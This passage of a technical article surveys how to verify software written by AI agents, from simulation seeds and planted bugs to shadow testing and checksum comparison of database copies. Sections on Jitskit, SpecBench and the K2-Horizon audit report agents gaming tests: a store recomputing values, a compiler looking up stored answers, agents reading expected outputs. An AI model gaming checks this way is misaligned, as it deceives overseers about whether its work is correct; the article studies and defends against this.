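| Measurements in staging | Compare the rules with real behaviour | Seconds to minutes |

The target was 500 seeds for each component. Once every component passed, the engineers ran 10 million seeds across all of them. They then tested the whole system against rules, for example that a consumer can read every acknowledged message and that a change of leader loses no writes.

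The simulation found one error that closely resembles the faults in replication services. Helix adds each message to a write-ahead log before doing anything else with it. The code removed a segment of the log from memory before syncing it to disk, and in one simulated run the disk failed at that moment. With no copy left in memory, Helix never retried the write and the data was lost. The fix keeps the segment in memory until the sync succeeds. The engineers believe that unit tests don't find this sort of error and that code review might occasionally.

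Helix reached about 93% of the disk's peak throughput and handled roughly 10,000 messages a second in staging. People defined the system and its rules, strengthened the simulator, set targets and approved changes to the architecture. Datadog's next project removes that human role.

Keles and colleagues say that the checks replaced code review as the main source of correctness in both projects. Their account supports this only in part. It describes one error in detail but doesn't state how many the simulator found, or how many were found later by other means. It doesn't compare the checks with ordinary testing, and neither system had reached production. The article also concludes that the monitoring platform will become the control layer for software that agents build, and Datadog sells monitoring. The engineers themselves raise the main objection, that incomplete rules can produce automated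 confidence in wrong behaviour.

### What 500 clean runs prove

If an error appears in one simulated run out of 1,000, the chance that it appears in none of 500 runs is 0.999^500, or 61%.

By the same calculation, if each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*). That falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean runs the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

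| Runs | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error | Upper limit on the failure rate if all are clean | Time at 5 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 83 minutes |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 4.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.03% | 14 hours |

If each run resembled one real crash, and the orders service restarted once a day, 500 clean runs would still be consistent with losing data about twice a year. Three thousand runs take one processor an afternoon, so there is little reason to stop at 500. At five seconds each, Datadog's 10 million seeds would take one processor about 19 months, or 200 processors about three days. If the seeds were split equally among five components, each would have had 2 million clean runs, which would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.5 per million runs.

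Short series of runs on real clusters prove much less. ArcadeDB, a database vendor, tested its own product with Jepsen's library and published 34 clean runs out of 34, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 9%. The tests had 42 possible combinations of six workloads and seven fault settings, so at least eight combinations never ran. ArcadeDB published its code and invited Jepsen to criticise it.

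These limits hold only for the conditions that the test produces. If the simulated warehouse never refuses part of a batch, 10 million clean seeds are no evidence that the code handles partial refusals correctly.

### Errors that survived heavy testing

TigerBeetle's developers built their database around simulation, using a simulator that runs a whole cluster with faulty clocks, disks and networks. Kingsbury found seven crashes besides the two safety errors mentioned earlier, one of which affected only a debugging feature added for the tests.

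The other error, in the query engine, often made queries with two conditions leave out results, even on healthy clusters. One query returned one transfer instead of nine. Four of TigerBeetle's generated tests searched the relevant indexes. Two of them never combined conditions, and the other two generated records that sat next to each other in every index, so the step that skips ahead between matches never ran. Running these tests with more seeds would not have found the error. After the developers made the records less predictable, one of the tests found it quickly.

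TigerBeetle's simulator missed one of the crashes for a similar reason. It damaged whole disk sectors, which the server detected with a checksum and repaired. Kingsbury flipped single bits, some of them in unused padding that the checksum did not cover. The server stopped when a later check found that the padding was no longer zero. A test of the orders service that only cuts the whole connection has the same gap, because it never produces a batch that the warehouse accepts in part.

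TigerBeetle paid for the report. Kingsbury credits much of the database's robustness to the simulator and other tests, and the small number of safety errors fits that view.

The timing error in SQLite's write-ahead log went undetected for 16 years. SQLite appends changes to a log and from time to time copies them into the main database file. According to the SQLite project, if one connection reset the log just as another started copying it, a marker could record that part of the new log had already been copied. A later copy would then skip that part, and a committed transaction would never reach the file. This is a case of *C* greater than *W* inside a single database. Developers found the error in March 2026. They estimate that it occurs no more often than faults in solid-state disks or errors from cosmic rays.

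Sverre, an engineer at Antithesis, had Claude set up the faulty version in the company's simulator, with a workload that wrote data and copied the log at the same time. The simulator found the error in 15 minutes, and the corrected version passed. If 15 minutes is typical, a run would have to go about 45 minutes without an error to give 95% confidence in a fix. Sverre knew that the error existed and which part of SQLite to exercise, and Antithesis was promoting its product. The result is good evidence that controlling timing finds errors that ordinary tests miss, but weaker evidence that a team would have found this one without knowing to look for it.

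### A weekend's system and four crash tests

*From specification to stress test* (Garner, 2026) describes a smaller case of agents working with fault tests. Garner, chief technology officer of the software firm JUXT, had Claude build a distributed system for tracking warehouse stock, mostly over a weekend. Garner specified the behaviour in Allium, a language JUXT develops, and wrote none of the code. The first version passed 103 unit tests, but every request in the first load test failed because nothing connected the running instances to each other.

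Later crash tests sent 400,000 events through four scenarios. They killed the main instance, the backup, both at once, and an instance during recovery. Three scenarios passed on the first attempt. The scenario that killed both instances failed because one reported its pre-crash progress while it was still recovering, and the other relied on that report and skipped events it should have processed. Claude found the cause and made each instance finish recovering before it reported its progress. All four scenarios then passed.

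The position ran ahead of the data, a common error that only a test with a crash would have shown. A recovery error can occur only once per crash, however many events surround it, so 400,000 events in four scenarios amount to only a handful of trials. Claude also wrote the crash tests that its own code had to pass.

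## Testing the tests when an agent wrote them

Claude wrote both Garner's stock-tracking system and the crash tests it had to pass. When one agent writes both, any misreading of the task goes into both the code and the tests. An agent that reads "new and changed orders" as excluding deletes will write a service that skips delete events and a test that expects the warehouse to keep a deleted order.

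Tests can also miss bugs when the agent hasn't misread anything. An agent told to make the tests pass may do so without doing the job. And an agent whose code is correct still tests only the cases it thought of, so a later change can break other cases without any test failing.

### The store that stored nothing

Agents in a project called Jitskit build key-value stores and speed them up over many rounds. One of these stores recomputed the benchmark's values instead of storing them. According to muratbuffalo's report of Ion Stoica's October 2026 talk, this made the store six times faster.

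*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), the project's own account, co-authored by Stoica, describes two separate versions. The one with the sixfold gain kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the 100-byte value from it, so the whole data set fitted in memory. The other kept only one bit per key and showed a 37-fold gain.

The sixfold version passed the correctness tests because every read returned the right bytes. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump after about 12 rounds without progress, read the code and found a random-number generator in the function that reads values. The remedy was to add a random tag to the values in each run so that no program could compute them in advance.

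One of Jitskit's four agents, the auditor, reads the code every few rounds and writes new tests. In one run it found an index that used each key directly as a position in an array, which works only if the keys are consecutive whole numbers. But ten audits missed a fault that let a reader receive half of an old value and half of a new one. It occurred three times in 675 million reads, and only a test that compared whole values exposed it.

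Some finished stores could still lose data. One dropped a write if it had to search more than 64 places for a free slot, which a comment in its code described as extremely rare. Another overwrote old keys when its buffer filled up, but the 30-second benchmark was too short to fill the buffer.

Tests of the orders service have a similar weakness if they use only a small table. With 20 orders, the service could empty the warehouse table and reload it from the source table after every change. It would pass any comparison of the two tables without handling delete events, but it could not keep up with 10 million orders.

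Outright cheating seems uncommon. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model developer's report, includes an audit of 500 passing runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The audit flagged 24 runs (4.8%), all on 10 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In eight of the flagged runs, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's setup files.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined features. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a C "compiler" that looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier, genuine compiler from the same run had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

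Such exploits were rare. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The orders service could fail this way too. Deletes and retries might each work alone, but a retry that arrives after a delete could restore the deleted row.

### Forty-eight versions of one program

One old defence against individual mistakes is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. It works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, with 27 student programmers, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

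Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, tried to write it in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

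On those inputs, 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Varying the agent system or programming language made little difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent systems, which also ran different models, and 55% of pairs in different languages. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

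Ron and colleagues then let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but the worst group failed 419 times. They conclude that the method is a useful engineering strategy.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares. The single worst program accounts for 218 of the average 387, and voting removes its errors because no other program shares most of them. The remainder is consistent with one shared mistake. If 18 programs fail on roughly the same 419 inputs, a group of three gives the wrong answer whenever it contains at least two of them. That is true of 31% of groups, and 31% of 419 is about 131.

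Three agents could likewise write three versions of the orders service, and the shop could accept any result that two of the three warehouses share. This would keep out an off-by-one error that occurs in only one version. But if two agents had read "new and changed orders" as excluding deletes, the shop would accept the leftover rows for deleted orders.

### What a second agent adds as tester

The same reasoning applies to a second agent that reviews the code or writes its tests. An agent from another company can misread the same unclear sentence, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent opinion. The strength of that evidence seems to depend more on what the second agent has seen than on who made it.

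Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions that five models wrote for short Python tasks. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation, after its faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, they caught 25%. Supplying the description along with the code hardly helped, so the models apparently based the tests' expected results on the code. The models were mostly small, and the researchers discarded the easiest faults, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than how low they are.

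Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write three small services and their tests. They then measured the tests with 46 planted faults.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The author of the code | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a new conversation | 85.1% |

One service had to recognise a repeated payment request even if the customer had logged in again since the first request. The author's code did this correctly, but its tests never covered it, so they all still passed when a planted fault tied the check to one login session. The second tester caught this fault and a similar one in 6 of 10 attempts.

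Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's lower score may reflect its ability rather than which company made it. Their experiment is good evidence that a new conversation finds forgotten cases. It didn't test whether a new conversation also corrects a misunderstood task, because every program the authoring model wrote was correct.

### Planting bugs

Sion and April's method works for any test suite, whoever wrote it. Testers call it mutation testing, and a program with a planted bug is a mutant. For the orders service it goes like this:

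1. Start with a version that passes all its tests.
2. Make one small change that breaks one of the rules for the copy.
3. Run the tests. Note whether any fails, and with what message.
4. Undo the change and plant the next bug.
5. For each bug that no test caught, write a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the original.

The message matters because any test will catch a bug that stops the service from starting, and that measures nothing. Most useful bugs are tiny. To save the checkpoint early, the reviewer swaps two lines:

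```python
save_checkpoint(changes[-1].position)    # planted bug: this line came second
write_until_accepted(changes)
```

Suppose a reviewer plants 20 bugs and the agent's tests catch 17.

| Kind of bug | Planted | Caught | Two of the bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | 5 | 5 | Ignore deletes; ignore deletes made during the snapshot |
| Row contents | 6 | 6 | Cut notes at 255 characters; write NULL as text |
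| Refused or failed writes | 5 | 4 | Ignore per-item errors; treat a timeout as success |
| Order and position | 4 | 2 | Save the checkpoint early; swap two changes to one row |

The tests scored 85%, but each of the three surviving bugs can lose data without triggering an alarm. These bugs are more useful than the score because each one shows which check is missing.

| Surviving bug | Why the tests passed | Missing check |
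|---|---|---|
| Ignore per-item errors | The simulated warehouse accepts every change | A reply with status 200 that refuses 20 of 500 changes |
| Save the checkpoint early | The tests stop the service only between batches | A kill before every outside call |
| Swap two changes to one row | No test changes an order twice in one batch | A workload that changes a few orders repeatedly |

A planted bug that passes the tests does not always reveal a gap in them. For example, a bug might swap the order of two changes to the same row. If the warehouse's `MERGE` statement compares version numbers, it keeps the newer change in either order, so the final table is the same and the reviewer can strike the swap from the list.

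After the reviewer adds the three checks, the tests will catch all 20 bugs. That result isn't a fair measurement, because the checks were added in response to those bugs, so the next measurement needs new ones. The agent that wrote the tests shouldn't choose them, because it will tend to think of cases it has already tested. Past failures, such as a lost replication slot or an update that erases a long note, are a better source. The main drawback is machine time. If the tests take ten minutes, 20 bugs take three hours and 20 minutes.

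Agents' tests do worse when the planted bugs are harder to find. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 165 open-source command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. Each program had an average of 74 planted bugs. Claude Opus 5's tests caught the most, 55.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%. Combining the tests of three models raised the share only from 54% to 59%. Yet programs that the best agents wrote from the same specifications passed more than 90% of the reference tests.

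Many of the missed bugs appeared only with a combination of inputs. A planted bug made one program ignore the second of several input files, but one model's tests supplied only one file. Other tests checked too little. One program produced a script for the wrong command shell, and the test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands. A test of the orders service that deletes one order and checks only the row count has the same flaw, because it would pass even if the service deleted the wrong order.

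These scores are lower than those of Sion and April partly because Egashira and colleagues used larger programs and chose bugs that few tests could catch. For 73% of the bugs, exactly one reference test failed. The programs did not involve crashes or lost connections, so the results don't show how well agents test for those.

Planted bugs can't reveal an error already in the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, compared coverage and mutation scores with the detection of real bugs, using more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java programs. The scores helped rank the models when the code was correct to begin with. The method doesn't apply to code that already has a bug, because step 1 requires every test to pass and so excludes any test that exposes the bug. The number of tests was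 a poor guide whether or not the code was correct to begin with.

Trying to plant a bug can still reveal a fault. For example, a reviewer who tries to remove the code that handles deletes may discover that it is missing.

Tests can also be too strict. A test that requires batches of exactly 500 changes will reject a correct service that ends each batch at a transaction boundary. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) therefore scores agents' checks against several valid implementations, to distinguish checks that follow the specification from those that only fit one program. For the orders service, the reviewer can run the tests on a second correct version with a different batch size.

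### Keeping the tester apart from the author

A person should settle the rules before any agent writes code or tests. The four rules for the orders service fit on a page, so the work is mainly understanding them and answering questions. In Sion and April's experiment, testers who saw only the specification raised at least one question about an unclear point in 91% of runs. An agent that doesn't ask such a question will guess, even when a shop manager could answer it in a minute.

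Each rule then needs at least one test that refers to it by number. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests tied to numbered clauses of the specification caught all 30 faulty programs, while tests written freely caught 18. The paper also warns against letting an agent repair code and tests together, because the agent can rewrite a correct test to match the faulty code.

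The coding agent can keep quick tests of its own, but the tests that decide a release should be stored where it can't write and run on a machine it can't alter. The drawback is that when a protected test is wrong, a correct program has to wait for a person to intervene.

Correct programs often failed Sion and April's tests. Their test runner called some tests without the inputs they needed, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference. They discovered this after the coding agent objected to the failures. Even after they fixed the runner, tests from the second conversation would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. A coding agent therefore needs a way to dispute a test, and a person has to decide whether the test is correct.

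**Some tests should use workloads that the agent never sees.** The generated tests for the orders table make this easy, since every new seed produces a new workload. The values must also be random in a way the agent can't predict, as the Jitskit work showed. When a hidden workload fails, the coding agent should receive the operations and the wrong result but not the test code, since it could otherwise write code to fit the test.

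Publishing more tests is not a reliable substitute for keeping some hidden. In *SpecBench*, adding combined features to the visible tests reduced the difference between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points for an SQL database but increased it by 25 points for a C compiler. Hidden tests lose some of their value as the agent sees their failures, so someone has to keep adding new kinds of operation as well as new seeds.

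A tester that sees the specification but not the code can't copy the author's mistakes, but it also can't see that the code acknowledges log positions from a background timer, which should have its own test. Sion and April solved this by having the tester write its first tests without the code, freezing those tests, and then showing it the code so it could add more. Of 220 detections, 27 came only from the first tests and 7 only from the later ones. Both stages together used about 126,000 tokens per service, compared with 67,000 for the first stage alone, so the first stage is the one to keep if money is short.

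### Can checks replace the reviewer?

In Datadog's Helix project, people still set the targets and approved changes to the design. Chen and Nalla, in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, describe a later Datadog system in which nobody reviews the code at all. It speeds up Unicron, a service that adds up customers' measurements as they arrive, in five steps:

1. The system writes one customer's settings into the code as constants.
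2. A language model proposes faster versions over several generations.
3. The verifier Verus proves that the libraries which decode messages never overflow or read invalid memory.
4. The server runs each candidate on production messages that the model never saw, and rejects it unless its output is identical to that of the current code.
5. The server switches to the new version without a restart.

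For one customer's queries, throughput rose 270%, from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second. On a second workload, it rose 541%. The hidden messages prevent a program from returning stored answers, as the fake C compiler did, because it can't have stored answers for new inputs.

Chen and Nalla say that full autonomy is possible here because a machine can check every property they care about. That depends on treating the current code as correct, so if it drops some measurements, a candidate must drop them too. The hidden messages also cover only situations that arose while the server was collecting them. Chen and Nalla don't report how many candidates the comparison rejected or whether any accepted candidate later proved wrong, so their account is better evidence of speed than of safety.

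There is a good case for relying on checks. Sion and April argue that people can't read code as fast as agents write it, and should examine the evidence about the code instead. A person would also be unlikely to find a fault that appears three times in 675 million reads. But in Jitskit, a person found the sixfold trick because the result looked too good, and no automated check at the time was designed to flag suspiciously fast results.

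Datadog's engineers objected to their earlier projects on the grounds that incomplete rules produce confidence in wrong behaviour. The objection also applies to planted bugs. If a rule allows extra orders in the warehouse, the tests can catch every planted bug that breaks the rule. Ignoring deletes doesn't break it, so nobody would count that as a bug.

Checks also depend on what their authors assume about the world. Stoica's example was the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which reported a massive missile attack on 5 October 1960. According to muratbuffalo, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signal, which nobody had allowed for. A simulated warehouse that accepts every change has the same problem on a smaller scale.

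Whether the shop needs a person to approve a change depends on whether it has a trusted result to compare with. If an agent only makes the orders service faster, the old and new versions can read the same changes and write to separate warehouse tables. The shop can release the new version without a reviewer if the tables match both in normal operation and under faults. If the shop instead decides to keep deleted orders for a year, the old version's output is no longer correct, and a person has to approve the new rule before any test can check it.

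## Comparing source and copy in production, and repairing the differences

Tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, so engineers also have to check a new service on real orders. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, describes a study of 19 efforts to recover lost data. The most common cases that users noticed involved software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases were slow, small losses that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug. Agents' code often logs nothing when something fails, so engineers have to look at the data itself.

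### Running the new service beside the old one

Suppose an agent has written a replacement for the shop's copying service. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes running the new version on a copy of production traffic while users still depend on the old one. For the orders table, the new service gets its own replication slot, so PostgreSQL sends it the same changes as the old one. It keeps its own checkpoint and writes to its own table, `orders_new`, while analysts continue to read `orders_old`.

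If the new service stops reading from the second slot, the backlog can fill the source's disk. The shop therefore needs an alarm on that backlog, and should drop the slot if the service stays down.

An engineer on Google's reliability podcast names stored data and speed, besides responses, as things that must match when one system replaces another. For a copying service the stored data matters most. Once both services have stopped at the same log position, two queries compare their tables:

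```sql
SELECT * FROM orders_old EXCEPT ALL SELECT * FROM orders_new;
SELECT * FROM orders_new EXCEPT ALL SELECT * FROM orders_old;
```

Both queries should return no rows. The first finds rows that the new service lost or changed, and only the second finds rows that it failed to delete. Without `ALL`, SQL removes duplicates before comparing, so an order that the new service wrote twice would not appear. In warehouses that don't support `EXCEPT ALL`, the shop also has to count rows per order number.

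Netflix used this two-way test when it replaced a tool that copies data out of the database Cassandra, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of a June 2026 post by the company. Its engineers investigated every difference immediately. They found subtle differences involving expired rows, consistency settings and the choice of backup, none of which were bugs in the new system.

A difference between the two tables doesn't show which one is wrong. If the old service lost 40 deletes in a failover last year, a correct new service will differ from it by 40 rows, and an engineer who makes the new table match the old one will copy the error. Engineers have to check each difference against the source. *Tap compare testing for service migration* also advises against adding features or removing bad behaviour until the outputs match, because intended differences make unintended ones harder to notice.

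The trial needs to be long enough to include rare events. In two weeks the source deletes 26,880 orders. If the new service loses none of them, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on its loss rate at 0.011%, which would allow about 78 lost deletes a year. That figure assumes that the service loses deletes one at a time, but in practice they disappear in groups during failovers and long stops, so two weeks without these events provide little evidence about such losses. The shop should keep the trial going until both services have been through a failover, a stop of more than 24 hours, a bulk archiving job, a new column and a month's end. It can cause the first four on purpose.

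Any of the following should stop the release:

- An order in `orders_new` still differs from the source after a second check, and nobody can explain why.
- The new service falls more than 15 minutes behind outside a planned stop.
- The comparison did not finish, or it covered fewer rows than the table holds.
- An engineer changed a row in `orders_new` on purpose and the comparison did not report it.

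The orders shop also needs a way to return to the old system after the switch. Lord explains in *Zero downtime migrations at petabyte scale* that PlanetScale, which hosts databases, starts copying changes from the new system to the old one at the moment of the switch, so customers can go back without losing what they wrote in the meantime. The shop can do this more simply by leaving the old service running for a few weeks after the release and having analysts read through a view that an engineer can point at either table.

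### Counts, sums, samples and marker rows

After the release, the shop regularly compares the warehouse with the source. The 40 rows left over from the 30-minute slot loss at 14:00 are a hard test for any comparison method. For simple arithmetic, suppose the source holds 10,000,000 orders and the warehouse 10,000,040.

| Method | Result for the 40 leftover rows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | Differs by 0.0004% | Wrong values, and equal numbers of missing and leftover rows |
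| Sum of order amounts | Differs by the value of the 40 orders | Errors that cancel, and every other column |
| Random sample of the copy | 750,000 rows for a 95% chance of one hit | Missing rows, and most rare errors |
| Random sample of the source | Finds none | Every leftover row |
| Checksums over 1,000 blocks | At most 40 blocks differ | Whatever the checksum formula ignores |
| Hash tree | Leads to the same blocks | The same, and faults in stored hashes |
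| Marker rows | Three markers left behind | Losses before the markers began, and kinds of change they don't imitate |

An exact count taken at the same log position on both sides would reveal the 40 rows. A count with a tolerance would not, and even an exact one can match by accident. Suppose the warehouse missed the transaction that replaced order 7301 (£90) with 7302 (£60) and 7303 (£30), and also kept a deleted order worth nothing:

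| | Source | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 7302 (£60), 7303 (£30) | 7301 (£90), 7150 (£0) |
| Count | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | £90 | £90 |

The count and the sum both match, although the two tables have no order in common.

The 3/*n* rule also gives the size of the random sample needed to find an error. Four in every million warehouse rows are leftover, so for a 95% chance of finding one, you need to sample about 3/0.000004, or 750,000, warehouse rows. Sampling the source can't find leftover rows, because they aren't in it. Common errors need much smaller samples. If 1% of rows had a wrong status, 300 rows would be enough.

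The shop hardly needs to sample a table this small. Ten million order numbers of 8 bytes each take 80 megabytes, so a program can fetch the complete sorted list from both the source and the copy and find every missing or leftover order. Adding an 8-byte hash of each row doubles the size and lets the program find wrong values too. The other methods become worthwhile for tables of billions of rows, or when the shop wants an alarm between full comparisons.

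A marker row is a fake order that the shop inserts and later deletes. Suppose a script adds one every ten minutes and deletes the previous one, and an alarm goes off if a marker is still in the warehouse 15 minutes after its deletion. During the half hour without a slot, the service would have missed three of these deletes, and the alarm would have stayed on after the service caught up. Markers would catch a five-second gap only 0.8% of the time. They imitate only the simplest changes, so they don't help with cascading deletes, dropped partitions or long notes. Revenue reports have to exclude the marker rows.

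### Checksums over blocks of rows

A block checksum summarises many rows in one number. The program divides the order numbers into 1,000 blocks of about 10,000 rows, and each database computes a count and a checksum for every block. The program compares the 1,000 pairs of results and rereads only the blocks that differ. The 40 leftover rows can affect at most 40 blocks, so the program rereads at most about 400,000 rows, or 4% of the table. If their order numbers were consecutive, it might reread only one block.

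The comparison has to use the same key ranges for the source and the copy, with the first and last ranges left open-ended. It is easy to write a program that instead reads 10,000 orders from the source and then queries the warehouse for those same order numbers. That program will miss any row that exists only in the warehouse and report a perfect match.

The checksum formula matters too. The manual for Percona's *pt-table-checksum*, a widely used MySQL tool, describes a row count and a CRC32 checksum for each block. The tool computes a CRC32 for each row and combines the results with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 where they differ. Any number XORed with itself gives zero, so a pair of identical rows has no effect on the checksum.

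An XOR checksum can miss errors in a table with no primary key, because identical rows cancel in pairs. If an order has two identical lines for a blue mug at the source, and the copy wrongly has two identical lines for a red mug, each pair cancels and the checksums match. The row counts match too. If the copy instead had three blue-mug lines where the source had one, the checksums would still match, but the row counts would differ by two.

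CRC32 can also hide errors when the row checksums are combined with XOR. Changing one character in a string changes its CRC32 by a pattern that depends only on the change and its distance from the end of the string. Suppose the copy misses a status change from "P" to "S" on two orders, and the columns after the status have the same total length in both. The two checksums are then off by the same pattern, so XOR cancels the differences and the block passes. The same happens with any even number of such orders.

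Percona's *How to avoid hash collisions when using MySQL's CRC32 function* describes a four-row table for which pt-table-checksum reported no differences although the rows differed, and traces the error to the XOR step. In *False negatives from pt-table-checksum*, a user who extracted the query called the problem serious. Percona's manual warns that CRC32 is prone to collisions but notes that it is faster than MD5 or SHA1. Random collisions occur in only about one in four billion differing blocks, so the main risk comes from regular data, which is common in databases. For the orders table, using a stronger hash for each row and combining the hashes by addition instead of XOR avoids the problems with both CRC32 and XOR.

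Comparing two different database products causes false alarms, because one may print an amount as 30.0 and the other as 30.00, which makes nearly every block differ. Engineers then convert the values to a common format before hashing, but each conversion can hide a real error. For example, if the query turns missing notes into empty strings, it can no longer detect a service that confuses the two. Cockroach Labs' *MOLT Verify*, a tool for checking migrations, also compares column types and other definitions, so it would reveal a warehouse column too short for the shop's notes before any long note arrived.

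A hash tree adds levels above the blocks. Each group of ten blocks gets a hash of its blocks' hashes, each group of ten groups gets another, and so on up to a single root. If two tables are identical, the program only has to compare their roots. With 40 scattered differences in 1,000 blocks, it compares up to 511 hashes instead of 1,000. That saves almost no work, because the databases still have to read every row to compute the hashes. Trees help when a database stores the hashes and updates them with each write. Those hashes must come from the stored rows. If the service updated them from change events, a delete that failed to match its row would change the tree but leave the row in place.

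*data-diff*, an open-source tool, applies the same idea without storing anything. It compares hashes of large blocks in both databases and keeps splitting the blocks that differ. It can compare different database products, such as PostgreSQL and the warehouse Snowflake, so it is close to what the shop needs. It takes about as long as counting the rows when few rows differ, and longer when many do.

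### Comparing tables that keep changing

At the shop's average rate, about 1,030 orders change in 20 minutes. If a program reads the source at 02:00 and the warehouse at 02:20, it will report more than a thousand differences, with the 40 leftover rows mixed in among them. There are two ways to avoid this.

One is to read both sides at the same log position. Vitess, an open-source system that spreads MySQL over many servers, has a command for this called VDiff. Lord describes its steps for each table:

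1. Stop the copying stream.
2. Open a consistent snapshot of the source and note its log position.
3. Run the stream until the copy reaches exactly that position, then stop it again.
4. Open a consistent snapshot of the copy.
5. Restart the stream, so that copying continues.
6. Read both snapshots in full and record every row that is missing, extra or different.

Copying stops only during the first four steps, no matter how long the comparison takes. The orders service could do the same if it had a command to run up to a given position and stop, and it is reasonable to ask an agent to add one. PostgreSQL's exported snapshots provide a consistent view of the source, and several warehouses can clone a table without duplicating its data.

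Vitess's *VDiff* also has a `resume` action, which lets a team compare once after the first copy and again shortly before the switch. The second run checks only rows whose keys are greater than the last one checked, so it would find errors in new orders but miss every lost delete among the old ones. Full comparisons can be slow, though. Vitess's developers wrote that an earlier version of VDiff could take more than a day on large tables.

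Percona's tool compares the data at the same log position without stopping anything. It runs each checksum query on the source as a statement that writes its result to a table. MySQL replicates the statement, and every replica runs it again when it reaches that point in the log. This requires statement-based replication and identical tables, so the tool can't check a warehouse. It adjusts the block size so that each block takes about half a second, and skips any that look too large. Since version 2.2.5, a skipped block produces a non-zero exit status. With earlier versions, a script that checked only the exit status could accept an incomplete comparison.

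The other way is to check again after a delay. The program keeps the list of about 1,070 differing orders, waits the 15 minutes that the progress rule allows, and then reads only those orders from both sides within a few seconds. Nearly all will match, but the 40 will still differ. A few others may differ because they changed again during those seconds, and a third reading removes them from the list. This method requires no change to the copying service, so it is the better choice for a shop that can't pause that service.

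Ghostferry, a tool Shopify built for moving live MySQL data between servers, checks rows as it copies them. It computes an MD5 fingerprint of each row it reads from the source, writes the row to the copy, then reads it back in the same transaction and compares fingerprints. When the log shows that a row has changed, Ghostferry queues the row's key and checks the row again later. During the final switch, it checks any rows still in the queue.

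Shopify says this inline check can miss some cases and recommends a second check that follows the target database's log. Ghostferry labels each of its own writes, and the second check fails the run if it finds an unlabeled write. Neither check reliably catches log events that Ghostferry skipped by resuming from the wrong position. For example, if Ghostferry never reads a delete, it doesn't add the key to its queue, so only a comparison that starts from the rows in the copy can find the missed delete.

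### Copying everything again

A team can also repair the copy by sending every row again, without first looking for differences. *DBLog* (Andreakis, 2020) describes how Netflix does this without locking tables or holding up new changes. DBLog writes a marker to a small table in the source, reads a block of rows, and writes a second marker. Both markers appear in the change log. If a row's key also appears in the log between the markers, DBLog discards the row it read, because the log may hold a newer version. It sends the remaining rows just after the second marker. Operators could run it for a whole table or for chosen keys, including to repair damage downstream. By 2020, about 30 production services at Netflix used it.

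*A Theoretical Study of DBLog* (Andreakis, 2026) uses a proof checker to prove that replaying these rows together with the log reproduces the source's exact state at one log position, even though DBLog read the blocks at different times. The proof assumes that the log is complete and that each block reflects the source at a single log position. It covers what DBLog sends, not whether the warehouse applies it.

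On its own, the 2020 algorithm would leave the 40 leftover rows in place, as any new snapshot does. In the 2026 model, reading a block also records which keys are absent, and replaying an absence deletes the key. A service can do this by waiting until the warehouse has applied the log up to the second marker, then deleting every warehouse order in the block's range that appears neither in the rows it read nor in the log between the markers. A reviewer should look for that step in any agent-written "resync" function, since most of the function will work without it.

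### Repairing the 40 rows

Suppose the shop runs a full comparison every Sunday, and one Sunday it finds 40 orders that exist only in the warehouse. Deleting them takes one statement, but doing so before finding the cause would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

If the service is still losing deletes, the shop prevents further damage by pausing it and letting PostgreSQL hold the log, provided the disk has room. In March 2012 Google found that a redesigned clean-up program for its music service had removed about 600,000 references to audio files that users still wanted. Engineers switched the program off, then split into one group that recovered data and another that looked for the bug. The second group first blamed a storage service, but the cause was that two stages of the program depended on each other's timing, and the stages had slowed as the data grew.

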